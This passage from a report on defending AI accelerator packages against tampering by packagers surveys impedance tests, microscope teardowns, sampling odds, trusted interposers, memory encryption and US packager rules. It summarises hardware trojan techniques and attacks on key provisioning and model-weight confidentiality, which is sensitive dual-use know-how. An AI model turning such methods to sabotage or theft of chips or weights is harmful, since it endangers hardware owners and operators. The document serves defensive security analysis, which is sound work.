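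Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023) note in *ImpedanceVerif* that other researchers have used this method to detect malicious implants on circuit-board wires very precisely. It should also work on a substrate, because the substrate's signal wires end at contacts on the outside of the package. The wires between the processor and its memory have no outside contacts, so only circuits inside the dies could test them.

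### Power-network impedance

All the parts of a package share a network of copper, bumps and capacitors that supplies their power. The network's impedance, or opposition to alternating current, depends mostly on large circuit board components at low frequencies and more on the small structures inside the package at high frequencies. Adding or removing a part changes the impedance slightly even if the part is inactive, so an inspector can detect a dormant trojan without knowing how to trigger it.

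Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik tested this on circuit boards with FPGAs, chips whose logic the user can reprogram. They programmed part of the FPGA to draw pulses of current at 152 frequencies, up to 588 MHz, and another part to measure how far the voltage fell. A full scan took seconds.

| Change to the board | Largest change in impedance | Compared with an untouched board |
|---|---|---|
| None, measured on different days | 1.67 mΩ | 1 |
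| Three or eight small capacitors removed | 3.8–6 mΩ | 2–4 times |
| Probe held near the chip without contact | 13.7 mΩ | 8 times |
| Part of the chip's package polished away | 18.5 mΩ | 11 times |

The researchers compared each board with its own earlier measurements. That is the right way to detect someone who opens a finished package during shipping or in a data centre, but if a packager tampers before the first measurement, the altered unit is recorded as the genuine one. The same limit applies to *BackMon* (Mosavirik and Tajik, 2024), which used the technique on a 16 nm AMD chip, at different temperatures, to detect attempts to expose the back of the silicon.

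Comparing one chip with another is harder, because no two are identical. Mosavirik, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Silicon Echoes*, tried it with a laboratory instrument that sends sine waves into the power network and records the echo. The network's impedance is 50 × (1 + S₁₁)/(1 − S₁₁) ohms, where S₁₁ is the size and timing of the echo relative to the original wave.

The researchers loaded an encryption circuit into an FPGA, with and without one of three trojans, each 1.8% to 2.9% of the circuit's size. They stopped the clock, left the trojan inactive and kept everything else in the same position, so that only the trojan differed. At about 1.66 GHz, adding the largest trojan changed the echo 26 times as much as repeating the measurement did.

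The team then repeated the comparison across three boards. Every altered chip differed from every clean chip more than any two clean chips differed from each other. One scan takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds, so a manufacturer could test every unit. But three boards is a very small sample, and the team accepts that the scan might miss a change to a single transistor.

The method would be much harder to use on accelerators. The team chose boards with no decoupling capacitors on the chip's main supply, but an accelerator package contains many, which would probably mask much of the signal from the interposer. The method is also sensitive to harmless differences. Placing a heat sink on the chip changed the echo, so a new batch of heat-conducting film might look like tampering.

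Among published tests, *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) used the hardware closest to an accelerator package, an AMD product in which three FPGA dies and HBM share a silicon interposer. One die drew current at chosen frequencies and measured the response of the shared power network. These measurements could distinguish a neighbouring die with a dormant trojan from one without, and a design with 129 connections across the interposer from an otherwise identical one with 133.

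The person checking the chip picks a random set of sensors, current sources and frequencies each time to stop a tamperer from replaying an old reading. The processor die would need all of these built in, along with stored readings from a trusted unit for comparison.

The interposer result is promising but indirect, because Monfared and colleagues reprogrammed the dies to use four more wires and left the physical interposer unchanged. Using those wires also changes the circuits at both ends. Nobody has yet shown that the method can pick out one altered interposer among thousands of normal ones. Tajik co-authored all four of these impedance studies, so confirmation by an unrelated group would make them more convincing.

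### Teardown and electron microscopy

The most thorough way to inspect a package is to take it apart. A technician mills away the resin, polishes the silicon and photographs it with a scanning electron microscope, then removes the next layer and repeats. Milling is accurate to about 2 µm, according to Xi and colleagues, and the polished surface has to be level to within 100 nm.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues measured how well this works for hidden changes in logic circuits. They used four chips that Moos had designed and sent for manufacture earlier, along with the original design files. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so Moos instead changed ten places in each file. In total, he changed 40 of 3.4 million logic cells, the small standard circuits from which designers build a chip. The others then photographed the chips from the back and used software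 to look for differences between the photographs and the altered files, without knowing how many there were or where.

| Manufacturing process | Area | Microscope time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

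Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the team found 37 of the 40 changes. Software caught all 16 cells that appeared where the design had only filler. The three missed changes were all at 28 nm, and in each case one cell had replaced another. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms, and on the smallest chip a single speck could hide a whole row of cells. Someone has to check each alarm by eye, which is manageable for 517 alarms but not for the number that a processor thousands of times as large would produce.

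Moos placed the changes at random, but a real tamperer would choose more carefully. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. Their improved software, which compares the positions of the small metal contacts in each cell, found all 40 changes. However, they also found pairs of cells that do different jobs but look the same from the back. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, most of which consisted of a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it.

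Dorschel and colleagues then designed a processor in which swapping just two of these cells gave every program full control of the machine. They confirmed in simulation that the design worked, but did not manufacture it. Images that show how the silicon was doped might distinguish the cells, but imaging a whole die this way would be expensive. It is cheaper for designers to avoid the cells that look alike.

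Passive interposers and bridges are easier to inspect than these chips. They have no logic cells to mistake for one another, and finding an added transistor would be like finding the cells in filler space, which the team always did. But interposers are large. At the speed of the 28 nm scan, imaging one layer of a 2,700 mm² interposer would take more than 11 years. Because the wires are much wider than those on a die, the microscope could use pixels ten times as coarse, which would cut the time a hundredfold, to about six weeks per layer. At that pixel size, a 50 mm² bridge would take less than a day per layer.

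The HBM base die is the hardest part to inspect because it is full of legitimate transistors, covers roughly 100 mm² and is increasingly made on a process finer than 28 nm. Even at the imaging speed for 28 nm chips, one layer would take about five months on one microscope.

### The need for a trusted reference

An image is useful only if the inspector knows what the package should look like. The chip designer has the original design files for an interposer or a substrate, but factories rarely use those files unchanged. They add unconnected copper to keep the layers flat, and adjust line widths to allow for etching.

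An inspector can compare the finished part with the original design file, but this is slow because the inspector must account for every legitimate difference. Comparing the part with the factory's final file is quicker but much less safe, because if someone has altered that file, the altered part will match it. The designer can reduce the work by having software compare the two files before production starts.

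The accelerator's designer may have no design file for the HBM base die or any silicon parts inside the substrate, so only the supplier can properly verify them. Vashistha and colleagues found no common standard for checking purchased chiplets and no independent body that checks them.

Electrical methods usually need a trusted sample for comparison, rather than a design file. If someone has altered a mask, every unit made with it carries the same change, so comparing those units with one another won't reveal it. A sample supplied by the packager could also be altered, or it could be the only clean one.

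The designer can get around this by measuring a few packages and then tearing them down. If they are clean, their measurements can still serve as a reference. Researchers have also proposed sorting a large batch into groups with similar readings and tearing down one unit from each. Even a small group of altered units would then have one unit examined, rather than being overlooked among the clean ones.

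Simulation might replace a trusted sample. Mosavirik, Monfared and colleagues suggest calculating the expected impedance from the design files, and *Parasitic Circus* (2024) investigates whether circuit boards can be verified without one. For an accelerator package, the calculation would have to be accurate enough to distinguish a small trojan from normal variation in thousands of bumps and capacitors.

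### How many packages to open

If a share f of all units is altered and an inspector opens n units at random, the chance that at least one of them is altered is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If the inspector recognises the change in only a share r of the altered units opened, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − rf)ⁿ. The table shows how many units the inspector needs to open for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit.

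| Share of units altered | Every change recognised | Half recognised | One in ten recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 5 | 29 |
| 1% | About 300 | About 600 | About 3,000 |
| 100 in a million | About 30,000 | About 60,000 | About 300,000 |

At $20,000 to $40,000 per module, opening 300 accelerators would destroy $6 million to $12 million of hardware, which a large chip designer could afford. Opening 30,000 would destroy $600 million to $1.2 billion of hardware, not counting the cost of microscopes and the people to run them.

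The calculation with r assumes that misses are random and independent, but some are systematic. If a change is too fine for the instrument, or uses cells that look identical, the inspector will overlook it in every package, and opening a thousand is no better than opening one. The money is then better spent on a better microscope than on more packages.

The sample also has to be random, because a packager that chooses which units to hand over can choose clean ones. The designer should pick the units from delivered stock, which the packager no longer controls.

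If the designer opens 100 accelerators from a production run of 100,000 and recognises every change, someone who alters 10 units has a 1% chance of getting caught. The risk rises to about 10% for 100 altered units, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000.

How much teardowns constrain a tamperer depends on the tamperer's aim. Crippling a large part of a fleet means altering thousands of units, so even a modest number of teardowns creates a serious risk of detection. Stealing a single encryption key may take only one altered unit in the right place, which teardowns of a sample could easily miss.

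Stealing a whole model falls somewhere in between. If a model is spread over the 72 GPUs in a rack and the spy cannot choose where the altered units go, altering 90% of all production gives only a 0.05% chance (0.9⁷²) that every GPU in a given rack is altered. The spy needs to alter a much smaller share if they can combine leaks from many racks running the same model, or direct 72 altered units to the same rack. In the latter case, 100 random teardowns would have only a 7% chance of exposing the plan.

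A quick electrical test of every unit can greatly reduce the number that need to be torn down. If 10 units in 100,000 are altered, and an impedance test flags all 10 along with 1% of the clean ones, the designer has about 1,010 suspicious units, of which about 1% are altered. Opening about 300 of these gives roughly the same chance of finding an altered unit as opening 30,000 unscreened ones. A screening test can therefore be useful even if 99% of its alarms are false, although no published test has shown this level of accuracy on an accelerator.

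### Copied keys

Copying a chip's attestation key at final test leaves no mark on the chip, so none of these methods would reveal the theft.

Evidence can come only from outside the package. The provisioning equipment's logs might show an unexplained copy or transfer, or the same identity might appear in two data centres at once. A thief can avoid that overlap by using the key only while the real chip is switched off.

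## How chip designers and governments can rely less on the packager

Inspectors can only find tampering after it has happened. Designers can build accelerators so that a dishonest packager gains less from tampering, and buyers and governments can influence who handles the chips and who supervises the work. Researchers have so far tested most of the design measures only in simulation, and the most prominent government rule on packagers serves a purpose other than preventing tampering.

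### A trusted interposer

*2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) proposes an active interposer that checks all traffic between the dies. The designer buys fast but untrusted dies on the open market and has a trusted plant make the interposer, which can use an old manufacturing process. A 2026 survey of the same name (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues) suggests 65 or 90 nm, which a domestic plant could realistically offer.

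The interposer has a monitor in front of each memory. When a processor core sends a read or write request, the monitor checks it against a list of addresses that core may use and blocks it unless the list explicitly allows it. The monitor returns the same error whether an address is protected or simply unused, so a rogue die cannot map the memory by trial and error. A second check can stop a core from writing a particular value, such as a secret key, into shared memory. The interposer also attaches the sender's identity to each request, which prevents one die from posing as another.

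These monitors do not check the messages that keep the cores' caches coherent. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated attack that uses these messages. A spy program on one die wrote to one group of addresses to signal a 1 and to another group to signal a 0. Each write triggered a broadcast to make other dies discard their old copies of the data, and a trojan on another die read the signal from those broadcasts. The channel carried about 4.2 Mbit/s without breaking any rule of the protocol.

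Their defence uses two kinds of checker. The first sits where each die's traffic enters the interposer and checks every message's sender, type and address against a table of permissions. If a message breaks the rules, the whole system stops. The second sits beside the memory controllers and keeps broadcasts away from dies that aren't allowed to access the data. The table takes up only 1,024 bits, because it divides memory into 64 regions and gives each of eight dies two bits per region.

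In a simulation of 64 cores using the open RISC-V design, the checkers slowed single programs by about 4% on average. Programs slowed more when they often had to go beyond their caches to memory. The worst case, a program that missed its second-level cache 68% of the time, ran about 27% slower. AI workloads could therefore slow by more than the average, because a GPU constantly reads model weights from memory. Some pairs of programs ran slightly faster because the checkers removed unnecessary broadcasts.

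Williams and colleagues repeat the 4% figure, as does *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026). Both papers share authors with the original study and cite the same simulation, so they do not confirm the figure independently. Williams and colleagues also report that the secured design uses 3.2% less power than an unsecured one. But the unsecured design had a passive interposer, so this comparison does not isolate the checks' effect on power use.

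The simulated interposer was also very slow by the standards of AI hardware. It ran at 250 MHz with 64-bit links, so each link could carry 2 GB per second and the four memory controllers together could handle 8 GB per second. Rubin's memory traffic, at 22 TB per second, is 2,750 times as fast. Nobody appears to have shown such checkers working at that speed.

The main objection is that the scheme moves trust to the companies that make and fit the interposer. Chacon and colleagues write that only the interposer needs trusted manufacture. Nabeel and colleagues rightly require trusted assembly too, because a dishonest assembler could fit a false interposer. The scheme therefore protects a designer from its chip suppliers but not from its packager. It also gives up the main safeguard of a passive interposer, which is that it has no transistors.

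Current accelerators would benefit little from the scheme. The designer's own processor is allowed to read all of the HBM, so the permission list would block almost nothing, and an HBM base die could still copy the data it legitimately receives. The scheme would be more useful if accelerators began to combine processors from several vendors. Knechtel and colleagues describe the security of such combinations as a critical gap in the research.

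### Splitting the design between plants

In split manufacturing, one plant makes a chip's transistors and lowest wiring layers, and another adds the upper layers, so neither has the whole circuit. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) describes a similar approach for packages, with a trusted foundry making the interposer. The die makers then cannot see how their dies connect, which makes it harder to choose a useful place for a trojan.

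This does little against a packager, which has all the parts. *Securing Heterogeneous 2.5D ICs Against IP Theft through Dynamic Interposer Obfuscation*, by Talukdar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, proposes hiding the connections behind a network of switches that works only with the right key. For 16 wires, the network has at least 64 switches and therefore at least 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible settings. But the paper also considers an attacker who removes the switches and reconnects the wires directly, which leaves 16! (about 2 × 10¹³) possibilities, almost 900,000 times fewer.

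In tests, the switches increased power by 0.2% to 3% and wire length by 8% to 152%. They were meant to stop people from copying a design. Hiding the memory wires of an accelerator would be harder, because HBM follows a public standard that specifies what each contact does. Designers can more easily divide the information, for example by keeping test programs and keys away from the company that assembles the package.

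### Authenticating each die

The parts of a package could also prove their identities to one another, which would expose a counterfeit memory stack. In *AuthenTree* (2025), several dies carry out the check together using multi-party computation, so none has to reveal its secrets. The hardware adds as little as 0.48% to chip area and about 0.56% to power, and each check takes less than a microsecond.

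Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026), in *InterPUF*, make the interposer itself identifiable with a physically unclonable function, a circuit that turns random manufacturing differences into a fingerprint. The interposer sends two signals along matching routes and records which arrives first. Many such comparisons produce a 256-bit fingerprint. In simulation, the design adds 0.23% to the interposer's area and 0.072% to power.

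The same races could reveal some kinds of tampering. The interposer gradually speeds up the slower route until its signal wins, and the adjustment needed should be similar for every pair of matching routes. A hidden circuit that delays one route would make its pair stand out. An inspector would not need a trusted sample, because they would be comparing routes within the same interposer. However, an altered mask that slowed all the routes equally would not make any pair stand out.

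Tashdid and colleagues assume that someone trustworthy records the first fingerprints. If the packager does this, it could register a false part as genuine. The design also needs an interposer with reconfigurable wiring, which is still being researched. Passive interposers and bridges could not take part, because answering a challenge requires transistors, which they lack. A memory stack would still pass if its own maker had put a trojan in it, because these checks confirm only who made a part.

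### Encrypting memory traffic

Encrypting data on the processor die before sending it to HBM would protect more directly against a dishonest packager, because the interposer, bridges and memory would never hold a readable copy.

Recent papers disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell generation encrypts HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100 does, but at the time no cloud company offered a B100 in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) states that both Hopper and Blackwell control access to HBM without encrypting it. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026), a conference paper, also describes HBM in Nvidia's confidential computing as unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encryption of the PCIe and NVLink connections but says only that data in GPU memory is protected. Blackwell's HBM is probably unencrypted, judging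 by these papers and Nvidia's own documents.

*CloakLM* calls the overhead of encrypting HBM prohibitive. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a rough estimate of that overhead for the H100, assuming 75 arithmetic operations per byte. At 3 TB per second, that is 225 trillion operations per second, or about 11% of the chip's capacity. The paper assumes encryption would also use 11% of the chip's power, which would be about 80 W for a 700 W H100. At the same energy per byte, Rubin would need nearly 600 W. Dedicated encryption circuits should need far less power than general-purpose arithmetic, so the estimate is better read as an upper limit.

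Protecting data from changes takes more memory than keeping it secret. In the usual method, which Yang and Jog describe, the processor encrypts a counter with a secret key and combines the result with the data. Each small block of data has its own counter and an authentication code that reveals changes. A tree of further codes protects the counters, so nobody can replace a new block with an old one. Intel's SGX, an earlier system for protecting CPU memory, sets aside 25% of its protected memory for these counters and codes. The same share of Rubin's HBM would be 72 GB.

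A designer concerned only about theft could leave out the tree and the authentication codes. Larger blocks would also reduce the storage needed, and they suit model weights, which the GPU reads many times but seldom changes. The encryption should still produce different ciphertext each time the GPU writes the same data to the same address, because TEE.fail exploited a system whose encryption did not.

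If custom HBM moved the encryption circuit into the base die along with the memory controller, data would cross the interposer unencrypted, and the memory maker would have access to the keys.

### When a second packager helps

Using two packagers helps detect tampering if someone compares their work. Shayan, Basu and Karri (2020), in *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration*, examine a similar idea in which two chiplets that do the same job receive the same inputs and a circuit compares their outputs. They consider this safe only if the two chiplets come from different design suppliers, chiplet vendors and foundries, because a shared supplier could put the same trojan in both. They acknowledge that using more suppliers gives attackers more ways in.

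Two packagers may likewise share many of their parts and tools.

| Origin of the change | Shared by both packagers? | Would comparing their units reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| One packager's assembly line | No | Yes, if the sample includes an altered unit and the change is measurable |
| Interposer mask or bridge | Yes, if both buy from the same foundry | No |
| Substrate pattern | Yes, if both buy from the same board maker | No |
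| Insulating film | Probably | No |
| Test program | Yes, if the designer supplies one program to both | No |
| Copied keys | No | No, because copying does not change the chip |

Suppose a designer uses two packagers, and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that exactly one is compromised is 1.98%, and the chance that both are is 0.01%. A perfect comparison of their chips would therefore expose nearly every case in which a packager altered all its units. If the designer never compares the chips, adding the second packager raises the chance that some come from a compromised plant to 1.99%, up from 1%. A spy who needs only a few altered units can also choose the plant with weaker security, and random samples would probably miss those units.

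Comparing accelerators from two packagers is harder in practice because packagers use different resins and machines, which change electrical readings even when no one has tampered with the chip. X-ray images of the wiring would be easier to compare than impedance measurements. An operator can also run the same calculation on accelerators from both packagers. This would detect sabotage that alters results, but not a circuit that only leaks data. Repeating a random 1% of the steps takes about 1% more computing and gives a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects about 300 steps, if the software gives exactly repeatable results.

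### Custody records and staff on site

A custody record lists who held each wafer, die and package, and when. It is most useful for finding missing or extra parts. If 10,000 good dies enter a plant, the finished packages, rejects and leftover dies should account for all 10,000. The designer should collect entries from both sides of every handover, so that neither company can falsify a transfer alone. The record cannot show what happened to a part inside the plant.

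Designers can also install their own testers at a packager and send staff to run them. At final test, this gives the designer control over the test program, the results and the equipment that writes keys. Sending staff is less effective on the assembly line, where a few visitors cannot watch every machine day and night. Someone could bribe or coerce the designer's employees, so they need the same controls as the packager's staff.

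Moving some of the work to the designer's own site gives stronger protection. If a full system test took an hour per accelerator, testing 100,000 accelerators a month would require about 137 stations running nonstop. If writing keys took five minutes per accelerator, it would require only about 12. These times are assumptions, but they suggest that a designer could take over writing keys without taking over all of final test.

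### The US foundry due-diligence rule

The US government already keeps a list of approved packagers, but it is for export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* took effect on 16 January 2025. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that fabs had struggled to detect customers who misrepresented how powerful their chips were.

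The rule presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, which needs an export licence. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is approved or authorised, or if an approved OSAT packages the chip and attests to the approximate number of transistors in the finished product. The packager's count matters because a customer could order dies just below the transistor limit and have an OSAT combine them into a package above it.

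The original list names 24 companies, including TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung. King Yuan, the testing company often linked to Nvidia, is not on that list or in the June 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740*. King Yuan may still be able to test Nvidia's accelerators, because Nvidia is an approved designer and its chips can qualify that way. AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are also approved designers.

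The government chooses OSATs based on their export-control record, ownership, location and ability to prevent the diversion of computing resources. None of these criteria concerns hidden circuits or copied keys. Under the rule, the government in effect relies more on packagers, because it accepts their statements as evidence about other companies' chips.

The rule's present status is unclear. In May 2025 the Bureau announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a related regulation. The House Select Committee on China says in *Moolenaar* (2026) that this left doubt about whether foundries could ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. The committee also says Huawei used a front company to obtain millions of dies from TSMC through such exports in 2023 and 2024.

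The Bureau of Industry and Security still seems to regard the rule as valid. In April, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a deadline for designers from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the Bureau, told S&P Global that designers in allied countries could keep their authorised status in the meantime. In July, the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still included the procedure for joining the OSAT list. But in August, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, was still asking the Bureau to confirm that the rule applied.

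### Accreditation and equipment standards

A separate US programme does address tampering. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredits trusted suppliers for chip design, manufacture, packaging and testing, partly to secure the chain of custody and prevent unauthorised changes. The programme mainly serves military customers, who order far fewer chips than AI companies do. Extending it to accelerators would require a large packager to accept much stricter controls, and customers to pay for them. An accredited plant could still have a dishonest employee, so its chips would still need inspection.

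The industry body SEMI has published two standards on the security of factory equipment. SEMI E187 sets basic requirements for new machines, including supported operating systems, network protection and security logs. SEMI E188 covers checking machines for malware before and during installation. These measures address the kind of accident that hit TSMC in 2018 and would also hinder a network intruder. They do not stop a complicit factory from running an altered test program on a secure machine. The standards are voluntary unless a buyer writes them into its contracts.

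### What moving to Arizona would change

US subsidies have supported several parts of the packaging chain. In December 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Amkor up to $407 million for its Arizona campus and SK hynix up to $458 million for an HBM packaging plant in Indiana. It also awarded up to $75 million to Absolics, which is developing glass-core substrates in Georgia. A 2025 law raised the tax credit for chip plants from 25% to 35% of the investment, but companies had to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. The awards are modest for the industry, since ASE's capital budget for 2026 is about 26 times Amkor's award.

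Packaging in Arizona would put assembly under US law and make it easier for American designers and officials to visit. If final test moved there too, the same would apply to the people who write the keys into the chips. Many of the parts would still come from elsewhere.

| Part or step | Likely position once Arizona packaging opens | Remaining concern |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Arizona | Insiders and network intruders |
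| Final test and keys | Arizona, if the designer moves them there | Copied keys, altered test programs |
| Interposers and bridges | Taiwan, unless TSMC also makes them in Arizona | Altered masks or false bridges |
| HBM | Mostly South Korea | Changes to the base die |
| Substrates | Mostly Japan and Taiwan | Weak materials, false embedded parts |
| Insulating film | Mostly Japan | Early failure |

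Moving packaging and final test from Taiwan to Arizona would reduce the risk of spying more than the risk of sabotage. Stealing keys depends on access to the test floor, which would be in the United States. But a film maker could still ship a weak batch of film to substrate factories in Asia, and the substrates made with it would reach Arizona as easily as Taiwan. Customers outside the United States may benefit less, since the American government could pressure a plant on its own soil.

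A packager in either place can X-ray a sample of substrates when they arrive, before the dies and lid make the substrates' wiring harder to see. X-rays are less likely to reveal weak film, so the designer would also need to heat and cool sample boards repeatedly before approving each batch.
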